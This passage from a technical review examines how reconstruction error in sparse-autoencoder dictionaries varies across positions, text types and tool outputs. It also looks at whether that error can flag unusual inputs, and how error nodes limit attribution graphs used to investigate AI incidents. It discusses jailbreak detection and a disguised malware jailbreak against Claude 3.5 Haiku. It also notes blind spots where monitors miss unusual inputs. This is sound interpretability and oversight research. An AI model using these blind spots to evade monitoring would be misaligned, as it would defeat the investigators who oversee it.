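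However, a failure on the very first tokens may not matter much for a feature search. In a language model of this kind, each token can only use information from itself and the tokens before it, so the beginning-of-sequence token and any fixed markers directly after it have the same activations in every conversation. Those activations can't explain why the model misbehaved on one input and not another. Later in the conversation, the same markers can carry information from the system prompt, tool outputs and earlier turns, so a failure there may matter more.

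Where the extreme norms occur also depends on the model. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they are almost entirely at the first position, and excluding that position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to about 3–4% in both models. In Gemma 2 2B, they depend on the beginning-of-sequence token, and the share fell from 77% to 9% when Delisle and Tan ran the model without it. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction still held 99.7% of the variance after they excluded the first position and all special tokens. In a model like that, extreme norms are likely to occur in the middle of ordinary text as well.

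*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that fewer than one token in a thousand held essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B. In the other four models it covers, removing tokens with extreme norms changed the explained share by less than 0.03.

These tokens can make a dictionary look either worse or better than it is. In one Qwen Scope dictionary at layer 7, removing them reduced the unexplained share from 102% to 24%. At layer 18, removing them raised it from 23% to 33%. A comparison between incident text and ordinary text can therefore be misleading if one contains more of these tokens, so it is best to check the tokens separately.

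### Position and context length

Reconstruction error is unusually low on the first few tokens of a text. Lieberum and colleagues measured squared error by position for dictionaries at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, over sequences of 1,024 tokens. The error started near zero and rose quickly. For the residual stream, it then rose more and more slowly until it levelled off. For attention outputs, it was essentially flat after 100 tokens, and for MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.

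Reconstruction error is lower at the start of a document, probably because an early token has little context for its activation to represent. An investigator who compares a late token with the start will therefore see a rise in error that has nothing to do with the incident. After the start, position seems to matter little. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trained dictionaries on contexts of 1,024 tokens and found that every quality measure varied by less than 5% across positions, with cosine similarity staying between 0.954 and 0.957.

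A 2024 test of GPT-2 small seemed much more alarming. Its dictionaries were trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and the researchers ran them on sequences of 1,024. The squared error, the number of active features and the damage to the model's predictions looked normal up to about position 128, then all rose steeply. The rise was worst in the earliest layers, while in a late layer it didn't begin until about position 200.

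The short training sequences are the likely cause, because the dictionaries for Gemma and those in *AdaptiveK* showed no such break. Activation norms can't explain it, since they were slightly smaller at late positions. One possible reason is that GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and the dictionaries weren't trained on the vectors for positions after 128. That would explain the failure at the input layer, but it is less convincing in later layers, where activations are about ten times larger and the position vector is only a small part of them. Many newer models don't add position vectors this way, so they may degrade less, but the GPT-2 test can't show whether they do.

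Delisle and Tan ran a released dictionary for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small model, on about 100,000 tokens at each of three context lengths.

| Context length | Variance in the dominant direction | Total unexplained share | Unexplained share outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

Total error rises fivefold from the shortest to the longest context, but only because the dominant direction, which the dictionary reconstructs very well, makes up less of the variance in long contexts. Outside that direction, the error falls slightly.

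The headline score seems to get worse in longer contexts because extreme tokens make up a smaller share of the sequence. At 128 tokens, the dominant direction holds about 7.1 times as much variance as everything else together. The ratio is 2.0 at 512 tokens and 0.49 at 2,049, so it falls by a factor of roughly four each time the context becomes four times longer. We would expect this if each sequence had about the same number of extreme tokens, whatever its length. The dictionary still reconstructs the rest of the activation as well as it does in short contexts.

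This is good evidence against a general decline over the first two thousand tokens, but each figure is an average over all positions, so a problem confined to the last few hundred might not show. The longest sequences also joined several texts together, so many of the late tokens did not depend on a single long document the way late tokens in an agent's transcript do.

A search found no error measurements on contexts longer than 2,049 tokens, although some may exist. Incident transcripts can be many times longer. The dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* was trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, so a long transcript would far exceed its training length. The GPT-2 result is a reason to check for failure in such a case rather than assume it. An investigator can easily do this by running the dictionary on ordinary long documents and plotting the error by position.

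### Code and other kinds of text

Dictionaries generally do best on text like their training data. In one informal comparison, dictionaries trained on each of several datasets were tested on all of them. Those trained on one web collection worked fairly well on the others, but their squared error was two to three times higher than on their own collection. Those trained on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, reconstructed everything else poorly. The variance explained remained close to 100% in many of these cases, perhaps again because of a dominant direction.

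*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared single-domain dictionaries with the general ones from Gemma Scope and found that the single-domain dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity. A general dictionary therefore leaves out structure that a dictionary of the same kind could have learned from suitable text.

Unfamiliar text is not always harder for a dictionary to handle. Lieberum and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries on different parts of the Pile, which they were not trained on, and measured how much the dictionaries increased the model's loss. They did best on a set of generated mathematics problems, possibly because these are formulaic. They did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English. Poor reconstruction may therefore be a greater concern when an incident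 involves a language other than English than when it involves arithmetic.

For code, the clearest result is still Dorrell's GPT-2 test, which is evidence of a mild mismatch, not of a large increase in error.

Researchers applied a dictionary for the original Gemma 2B to a version fine-tuned to write Python, and it did much worse than on the base model. The test text was the dictionary's ordinary training data, so the experiment measured the effect of fine-tuning, not of code as an input. The same team found that a Mistral-7B dictionary still worked well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics. The activations of the two Mistral versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.67 for the two Gemma versions.

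Reconstruction error probably also depends on the type of string within the code. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that squared error falls as a sequence of tokens becomes more common, and that fewer features are active on common sequences. If this holds for code, standard keywords and repeated punctuation should be easier to reconstruct than unusual variable names, file paths and long identifiers. An average over a whole file would then combine many easy tokens with a few difficult ones.

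### Tool outputs

Shi, Peng and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. They studied why six chat models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families call tools when they shouldn't. They trained a dictionary for each model in two stages, first on about 50 million tokens of web text and then on about 10 million tokens from When2Call, a collection of tool-use prompts. These prompts combine the chat template, JSON descriptions of the available tools and a user's request.

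In all six models, the reconstruction loss jumped when the tool-use prompts began. It then fell smoothly to a new plateau as the dictionary adapted. Shi, Peng and colleagues attribute the jump to the change in the distribution of activations. After the second stage, five or fewer features were typically enough to predict tool calls almost as well as a dense probe did.

The loss jumped in six models from three families, which is fairly convincing evidence that a dictionary trained on web text does worse on this kind of prompt. It is hard to tell how much worse, because the loss is squared error, which also rises when activations are larger. The jump might even come mainly from a few template tokens with extreme norms, since the web text contained no chat template. The first stage of training was also very short compared with that of released dictionaries. Gemma Scope used between 4 and 16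 billion tokens, and a dictionary with that much training might reconstruct these prompts better.

Most of these prompts also consist of tool descriptions and requests, not the text that tools return. A search found no measurements on system logs, web pages fetched by an agent or complete agent transcripts. This gap is serious because the decisive information in an incident often arrives through a tool, as it did in the Mythos Preview case.

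Judging by the results for chat and code, the average error is probably somewhat higher on tool outputs than on web text, since the two differ. But many tool outputs are as formulaic as the mathematics problems on which Gemma Scope did best, so the average might rise very little. The difficult tokens would probably be rare strings, such as a particular file name or record value, which are also the tokens an investigator is likely to care about. If so, the average error on a tool output would be a poor guide to the error on the tokens that matter.

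Loss-based measures may be of limited use on user prompts and tool outputs. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a base dictionary on user prompts sometimes improved the chat model's predictions. Their explanation is that chat training does not teach a model to predict what users write. The same probably applies to tool outputs. If so, a small change in loss on those tokens would be weak evidence that the dictionary had preserved the information the model took from them. The effect on the model's next action would be a better measure.

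The table below gives the evidence for each type of input. "Confidence" means confidence in the direction and size of the effect on a typical current dictionary.

| Input type | Evidence | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text, with a dictionary from the base model | Galichin and colleagues, six models; early tests on Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 | Usually a rise of 7–8%, in points or relative terms; 16–19 points in the early tests; almost none in Qwen2.5 | High for a rise, moderate for its size |
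| Template tokens | No separate averages; partial success with refusal on the last template token | Unknown | Low |
| Tokens with extreme norms | Delisle and Tan; *Deep Latents, Long Memory*; early transfer tests | Complete failure if training left them out, otherwise often very small | High |
| Late positions within the training length | Lieberum and colleagues; *AdaptiveK* | A rise over the first tokens, then little change | Fairly high |
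| Positions beyond the training length | GPT-2 small, trained on 128 tokens and tested on 1,024 | Steep rise, worst in early layers | Moderate, from one old model |
| Contexts of about 2,000 tokens | Delisle and Tan, Pythia-160M | Slight fall outside the dominant direction, from 19.4% to 17.8% | Moderate, from one small model |
| Code | Dorrell's test on GPT-2; the effect of rare strings in *Tokenized SAEs* | Mild mismatch; rise in error uncertain | Low to moderate |
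| Languages other than English | Lieberum and colleagues, Europarl | Largest added loss of the Pile subsets tested | Moderate |
| Tool descriptions and requests | Shi, Peng and colleagues, six models | Clear jump in squared error, which further training reduced | High for a rise, low for its size |
| Tool outputs, logs and agent transcripts | None found | Unknown | Very low |

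## Can the error tell unusual inputs from ordinary ones?

Average reconstruction error is usually higher on chat text and tool-use prompts than on web text. But errors vary a lot within each kind of text and the ranges overlap, so the higher average alone does not make the error a good warning sign. For that, the error would need to be high on most inputs the dictionary handles badly and low on most others.

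Researchers usually study this as a detection problem, where an "unusual" input is one unlike the training data. Scores computed from a dictionary can detect large changes in text very well. The error's contribution to these scores is much less clear, because the most relevant study combines the error with feature activity.

### How to judge a detector

A detector scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of unusual inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

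Most papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random unusual input scores higher than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score ordinary inputs higher than unusual ones.

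Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a transcript has 5,000 tokens and the dictionary fails on ten of them. A detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tokens would flag nine real failures and about fifty ordinary tokens.

Studies also tend to score whole texts or images, while an investigator wants to judge single tokens. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and unusual tokens score 0.1 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones on average. The AUROC is then about 0.53 for single tokens and about 0.92 for averages over 400 independent tokens. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so averaging helps less than this in practice, but a result for whole texts probably still overstates how well a score works on one token.

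### Typos and jailbreaks in language models

*At the Edge of Understanding* starts from the idea that an unusual input can strain a dictionary in two ways. The dictionary may need more features to describe the input, or it may leave a larger error. The study's energy score adds the two together:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the dictionary's training data, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. The second term gives rare features more weight. With natural logarithms, a feature active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one active half the time has zero weight.

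The cleanest test used a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters, trained only on TinyStories. GPT-4 wrote these stories and they should contain no typos, so any typo would be new to the model. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. The researchers then put one typo in each affected word by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitalisation.

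The number of different features active in a text rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. At layer 6, the mean energy score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. It was 558.0 on fairly modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare, which is a sensible order.

The study also compared the energy score with two simpler ones. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average ordinary activation, relative to how much ordinary activations vary in that direction. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty.

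| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best, but it only modestly outperformed Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't need a dictionary. Misspelling a fifth of the words is a drastic change for a model trained on text without typos, yet the energy score still ranked the clean text as more unusual in almost one in five comparisons.

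When 80% of words had typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean texts detected 99.8% of the altered texts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. A threshold of three standard deviations detected 88.6% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. The best threshold depended on the type and intensity of the change, which an investigator would not know in advance.

The researchers repeated the typo test on Llama 3.1 8B, using a layer 19 dictionary that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on real chat conversations. With typos in 80% of words, the mean score on TinyStories rose from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores of clean and altered texts overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama had seen many typos in training. Yet typos in 5% of the words of exam questions cut Llama's accuracy on them from 66.7% to 51.0%.

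These results show little about how well the reconstruction error alone separates unusual inputs from ordinary ones. The study reports that error rose along with feature activity, but gives no AUROC for the error alone. The formula also leaves unclear how much the error contributes to the score. Taken literally, it gives an error term of 1 for a typical training token, so nearly all of the average score of 527.9 would come from the features. But if s was an average over the activation's 512 coordinates while the numerator was a sum, the error term would be about 512 and would make up nearly all of the score. Neither reading fits the study's description of the two terms as similar in scale.

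The test closest to a real incident used 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection written to get models to comply with requests they should refuse. Many present the request as part of a fictional scenario or as having a professional purpose. A judge model labeled 4,571 of the prompts as successful against Llama 3.1 8B and the other 5,367 as failed.

The researchers looked at the features active on the last token of each prompt. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, the successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and the unsuccessful ones 5.3. That comparison is partly circular because the researchers chose those features for their correlation with success. But the successful prompts also activated more features overall. A detector that used only the number of extra active features classified about 68% of the prompts correctly.

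That detector did not use reconstruction error, so the result is not evidence that jailbreaks have high error. Both groups of prompts were adversarial, so the test shows a moderate ability to separate successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from ordinary requests.

The method also needs a dictionary whose number of active features can vary, so the study excluded TopK dictionaries. A TopK dictionary cannot activate more features than usual for an unusual input, so such an input might mainly increase the error. If so, the error would be a better sign of unusual inputs for TopK dictionaries, but these experiments don't test this.

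### What detectors gain from the error

Several detectors use only the features. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) records which features are strongest at each layer of a language model and uses the pattern to detect text from outside an approved domain. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a score that counts the features that are active on a test example but never on trusted ones.

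In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) also detect unusual inputs without using reconstruction error. They trained dictionaries on several layers of image classifiers. For each new image, they measured the cosine similarity between its feature strengths and the average strengths for the class that the model predicted. After training, they used only the encoder, so the detector never reconstructs an activation.

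Karmacharya and colleagues compared reconstruction error with seven simpler detectors on images unlike the classifier's training classes. For a vision transformer, its average AUROC was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best alternative, which used Mahalanobis distance. For ResNet-50, an older type of network, the scores were closer, at 0.896 and 0.893. On the hardest set of images, the AUROC for the vision transformer was only 0.726, and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 83.8% of the unusual ones.

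Features alone can therefore support a strong detector, at least for images. For incidents, the result on the hardest set may be more informative than the average, since an incident transcript can look much like a harmless one.

The best evidence that the error can help comes from *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026), which studied PatchCore, a detector that finds defects in images of manufactured products. PatchCore compares the activation for each patch of an image with that of the most similar patch from normal images. De Santis and colleagues trained small dictionaries on these differences, then gave PatchCore only part of each difference vector. The results below are averages over 40 categories of images.

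| Part of the difference kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.8724 |
| Features only | 0.8368 |
| Reconstruction error only | 0.8697 |

Dropping the error reduced the AUROC by 0.036, while dropping the features reduced it by only 0.003. PatchCore scores a patch by its distance from the nearest normal patch, so the error-only result depends largely on the error's size, which was a good indicator of unusual inputs in this setting.

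However, these dictionaries were much weaker than those for language models. Each had 64 features, used at most four per patch, and typically learned from about 20 images. On new images, the cosine similarity between the true and rebuilt differences was only about 0.5. At that similarity, the rebuilt difference can explain at most a quarter of the true difference's squared length. The error contained at least three quarters of it, so it isn't surprising that the error preserved most of the signal. The error might be much less informative for a dictionary that misses only 15% of the variance.

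### Unusual inputs with low error

Low error does not show that an input is ordinary. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained a conventional autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used its error to detect other kinds of image. The AUROC was 1.0 for random noise, but 0.175 for photographs of house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey images. The last figure means that the grey images had lower error than the CIFAR-10 photographs in more than 99% of comparisons.

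Yoon and colleagues call this outlier reconstruction. It can happen because an input is simple, as with the grey images, or because it combines familiar parts in a new way. When they trained an autoencoder on every handwritten digit except 9, it could still rebuild 9s well, possibly because a 4 and a 7 overlap to make a similar shape. The AUROC for detecting the missing digit was 0.537, close to guessing, and 0.131 when the missing digit was 1.

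In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) showed mathematically that linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct inputs far from the normal data. They found similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders on tabular and image data.

A sparse dictionary can fail in the same way. Suppose an activation points along one feature's direction but is a hundred times longer than any seen in training. In a dictionary with a simple encoder, the feature's strength grows roughly in proportion, so the rebuilt activation can still match the original closely. The unusual input then shows up in the feature's strength but not in the error.

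Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, had already proposed handling such cases by also measuring how unusual the autoencoder's internal code was. This often improved detection on images. For sparse dictionaries, the equivalent is to check for unusual feature strengths or combinations as well as large errors.

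If a dictionary reconstructs unusual inputs well, that is a smaller problem for a feature search than for a general alarm. An investigator mainly needs to know whether the dictionary captured the activation, and low error is direct evidence that it captured most of the activation, however strange the input. But low error doesn't show that the feature labels still apply, for example if researchers derived them from web text and the incident involves code.

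Reconstruction error can also work very well when researchers design the autoencoder for one detection task. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier at each layer to estimate how unsafe a prompt was. They then trained a small autoencoder on each safe prompt's list of estimates and treated high error as a sign of an attack.

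Across six types of attack that were absent from training, Liang and colleagues' method had an average AUROC between 0.97 and 0.98 on each of three models. The best existing detector averaged between 0.82 and 0.94, depending on the model. But their method did not use a sparse dictionary, and their classifiers had already removed nearly everything unrelated to safety. A general-purpose dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation, so its error also includes much that is unrelated to attacks.

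### Large errors from large activations

The size of the activation also affects the error. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explains why for autoencoders with a common type of activation function. As long as the same internal units stay active, the rebuilt vector is a matrix times the input plus a constant, x̂ = Γx + B. The error therefore satisfies

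‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

where I is the identity matrix and ‖I − Γ‖ is the most that I − Γ can stretch any vector. The upper limit on the error grows with the norm of the input. Many sparse autoencoders have the same form. If the constant is small and the same features stay active, doubling the activation roughly doubles the error and quadruples the squared error. A higher squared error on an incident token may then mean only that the token has a larger norm.

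In image classifiers, unusual inputs often produce smaller activations than familiar ones, which can make their reconstruction error smaller and so hide them. Zhou tested an autoencoder on the activations of a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. For cropped images from another collection, the AUROC was 0.075 with the plain error and 0.981 after dividing the error by the norm of the activation. On four other sets, the AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.82 with the plain error and at least 0.948 after the division.

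The energy score does not include this correction. It divides every squared error by the same constant, and the feature strengths in its second term also tend to grow with the norm. Larger activations could therefore cause part of the score's increase on misspelled text. They probably don't cause all of it, because the norm predicted the error much less well than the full activation did in most layers of Gemma 2 9B.

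Dividing both sides of the inequality by ‖x‖ doesn't completely remove the problem, because it leaves the term ‖B‖/‖x‖, which grows as the activation shrinks. A token with a very small norm can have a large relative error simply because of the constant ‖B‖. So it makes sense to use relative error and to compare tokens with similar norms.

### Choosing ordinary tokens for comparison

Whether an error looks suspicious can depend on which ordinary inputs it is compared with. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which describes the same kind of detector as Liang and colleagues, used one set of safe inputs to choose the threshold and another to test it. Errors were consistently smaller on the first set, so a threshold just above them would have flagged many safe inputs in the second. A higher threshold still worked because most attacks had much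 larger errors than either set, but an investigator can't count on such a wide gap.

The fairest comparison for the error on an incident token is the error on ordinary tokens from the same layer, the same type of text and a similar position, since the error can vary with all three. Where possible, the tokens should also be of the same kind, for example both template markers or both file paths. Harmless transcripts from the same deployed system are probably the best source, since they have the same system prompt and tool formats.

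Suppose the suspicious token is part of a file path in a tool output, about 6,000 tokens into a transcript, and the dictionary leaves 35% of its activation unexplained. Perhaps only 1% of tokens in web text have an unexplained share that high. But if 40% of tokens in similar file paths from harmless transcripts do, the error is no sign that anything unusual happened at this token, although the dictionary has still missed 35% of the activation.

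It also helps to choose which incident tokens to test before looking at their errors. If an investigator checks 1,000 tokens against the 99th percentile of a well-matched comparison set, about ten will exceed it by chance. A high error is much stronger evidence on a token chosen in advance, such as the one where the model committed to the harmful action.

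## Attribution graphs of single prompts

The effect of a token's error on what the model does next depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Suppose a later feature depends on only one direction of the activation. An error of length 10 at right angles to that direction doesn't affect the feature, but an error of length 2 along it does. Comparing the error's size with that on ordinary tokens can't distinguish these cases. An attribution graph can, at least approximately, because it estimates how much each feature, token and error contributed to one particular output.

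### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues start with a "replacement model", a copy of the original model that uses a cross-layer transcoder's predictions in place of the true MLP outputs. On its own, it is a poor substitute because an error at one layer feeds into the next. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were moderately hard, as the test included only those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

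The researchers then adapt the copy to one prompt. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. An attention pattern is the set of weights an attention layer uses to determine how much information each token takes from itself and the tokens before it. Finally, they freeze the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.

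The adapted copy gives exactly the same output as the original model, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the reconstruction errors are specific to that input. As before, an exact match is not evidence that the dictionary is good.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. With attention and rescaling frozen, the direct effect of one node on another is linear, so a single number can describe it:

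edge from feature s to feature t = a_s × (d_s · J w_t)

edge from an error node to feature t = e · J w_t

Here a_s is the strength of feature s, d_s is its direction, and w_t is the encoder direction of feature t. The matrix J describes how a vector at the first location reaches the second, directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention layers. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its edge is a sum of such terms.

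Apart from constants, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the encoder applies its threshold. If a feature's input is 10 and error nodes supply 6 of it, the tokens and other features in the graph supply the remaining 4.

### Error nodes as dead ends

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The method measures the error on the prompt and then treats it as fixed, so the graph doesn't show how earlier layers and tokens produced it. An investigator tracing a behaviour backwards therefore has to stop at an error node, even if the error has a simple cause, such as a word in the system prompt.

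Each error node belongs to a particular layer and token, so an influential one at least shows where the unexplained part entered, which a list of active features does not. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say they include error nodes because they show how incomplete an explanation is.

Not every later study has kept the error nodes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes graphs with only input, feature and output nodes. Such a graph can look complete even when most of the influence came from the reconstruction error.

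### Scoring the influence of errors

Most nodes affect the output through other nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues measure a node's importance by adding up all its paths to the output, not just its direct edges. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. This gives a matrix A, in which the entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes from s.

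Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Edges only run from earlier to later layers, so no path can loop and the sum ends after a finite number of terms. Multiplying B by A removes the first term, so B − AB = A, or (I − A)B = A. Solving for B gives

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The row of B for the output gives the influence of every node on it. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the method averages their rows, weighted by probability.

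Two scores summarise the role of the errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and travels through features. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from error nodes. The average covers every node that has inputs, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

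An invented graph with five nodes shows how far apart the two scores can be. A user makes a harmful request, represented by one token T with an error node E. Feature H stands for harmful requests, feature R for refusal, and the output O is the first word of a refusal. The table gives the matrix A without the rows for T and E, because those nodes have no inputs.

| Target | From T | From E | From H | From R |
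|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| O | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

R has an influence of 0.8 on the output. H acts only through R, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The token acts directly and through H, which gives 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.344. The error node acts through R and H, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.656. The token and error influences add up to 1 because every path back from the output ends at either a token or an error.

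The replacement score is therefore 0.344. For completeness, the shares of input not due to errors are 1 for O, 0.9 for R and 0.2 for H, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.72:

(1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.72) = 0.74

The graph explains the last steps before the refusal well, which fits its fairly high completeness score of 0.74. But almost two thirds of the influence starts in the error node, so the graph explains little about why the model treated the request as harmful. The replacement score is therefore more relevant than completeness for an investigator looking for the origin of a behaviour.

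Both scores can exaggerate the importance of errors because they use absolute values, which ignore cancellation. Suppose a feature receives +5 from a token, +4 from one error node and −4 from another. The errors have no net effect, but they count for 8/13 of the input, or about 62%.

The influence measure predicts the real effects of features reasonably well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn, compared the change in later features with the influence in the graph, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This test did not cover error nodes, which need separate experiments.

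### What the published figures measure

The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. These errors measure how badly each dictionary predicts the MLP outputs, averaged over layers, so an error of 21.7% does not mean that the dictionary misses 21.7% of the influence on a given output.

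The most quoted graph scores come from the 18-layer model.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores come from a single prompt, a fragment of patent-office text ("Examiner interviews are available via") that the model completes with "telephone". The survey figure mentioned earlier, 39% of influence passing through error nodes, probably describes the same prompt, since it equals 1 − 0.61. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 short pieces of text and found the same pattern. Changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, and adding features helped less and less.

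The two dictionaries have almost the same completeness, so the difference in replacement is probably due to path length. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from errors, a two-step path retains 64% of the influence and a four-step path retains 41%. Behaviour that requires many internal steps should therefore be harder to trace to its origin, even if the dictionary is equally good at each step.

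Scores also depend on pruning. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers usually keep only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. The discarded nodes then count as errors. On one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. An investigator who wants to judge the dictionary should therefore use the unpruned graph's score.

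According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the versions of the scores on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, give credit only for features that someone has grouped into a labelled subgraph. A low score there may mean only that nobody has labelled much of the graph yet.

### A refusal with no traceable origin

All these scores come from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues describe the clearest example of what can happen on an unusual input, an attempted jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked for malware but disguised the request with scrambled spelling and random capital letters, and the model refused.

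In the graph for the refusal, features related to refusal were active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn. But on the tokens of the disguised request, almost all the nodes were error nodes. The researchers could not trace the refusal features back to anything in the request.

The refusal has at least two possible explanations. The model may have decoded the scrambled words and detected a request for malware, or it may have refused because scrambled text looks like an attack, whatever it means. The difference matters for safety because, in the second case, the model might comply with the same request in a less suspicious disguise. The graph can't show which explanation is right, because the evidence is in the error nodes.

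Refusals of more ordinary requests were easier to explain. Lindsey and colleagues found that general features for harmful requests receive input from many features for specific kinds of harm, so the dictionary did have features for harm and refusal. Its training data included fine-tuning data as well as ordinary documents, so an unfamiliar chat format is unlikely to be the main cause. Ameisen and colleagues blame the unusual text, which seems right, although they don't report a graph of the same request in normal spelling.

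This example is a single prompt, and the researchers give no replacement score for it. It shows that a dictionary can fail almost completely on the tokens that matter while the model still responds sensibly to them, though how often this happens is unknown.

Error nodes can also limit the analysis of ordinary prompts. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found "correct answer" features on the correct option and some of the features that seemed to produce them, but they could not explain the mechanism further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

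Sometimes an expected feature doesn't appear. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming poems written by Haiku, and in only about half of them found features for the rhyming word before the model began the line. The graphs alone don't show whether the model did not plan ahead in the other half, or did plan ahead but the dictionary had no features for the planned words.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts, which were not a random sample. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the computation. Reconstruction errors were one reason for the failures. Others were frozen attention, the role of inactive features, graphs too complex to summarise, and features that were too specific. For example, no feature was active on all of a set of twelve prompts that the model completed with "during".

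### Longer transcripts and failed runs

Most of these prompts were a sentence or two long. An incident transcript is much harder to trace, because 5,000 tokens with 235 active features each would give about 1.2 million feature nodes, and the method needs a separate calculation for the inputs of each node. For this reason, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building these graphs, lets users limit the number of nodes. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can also explore only the most influential nodes and treat the rest as errors, in which case the error share includes features left untraced for lack of computing time.

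Each graph also explains the choice of only one token. A harmful action usually takes many tokens, so the investigator first has to decide at which token the model committed to it.

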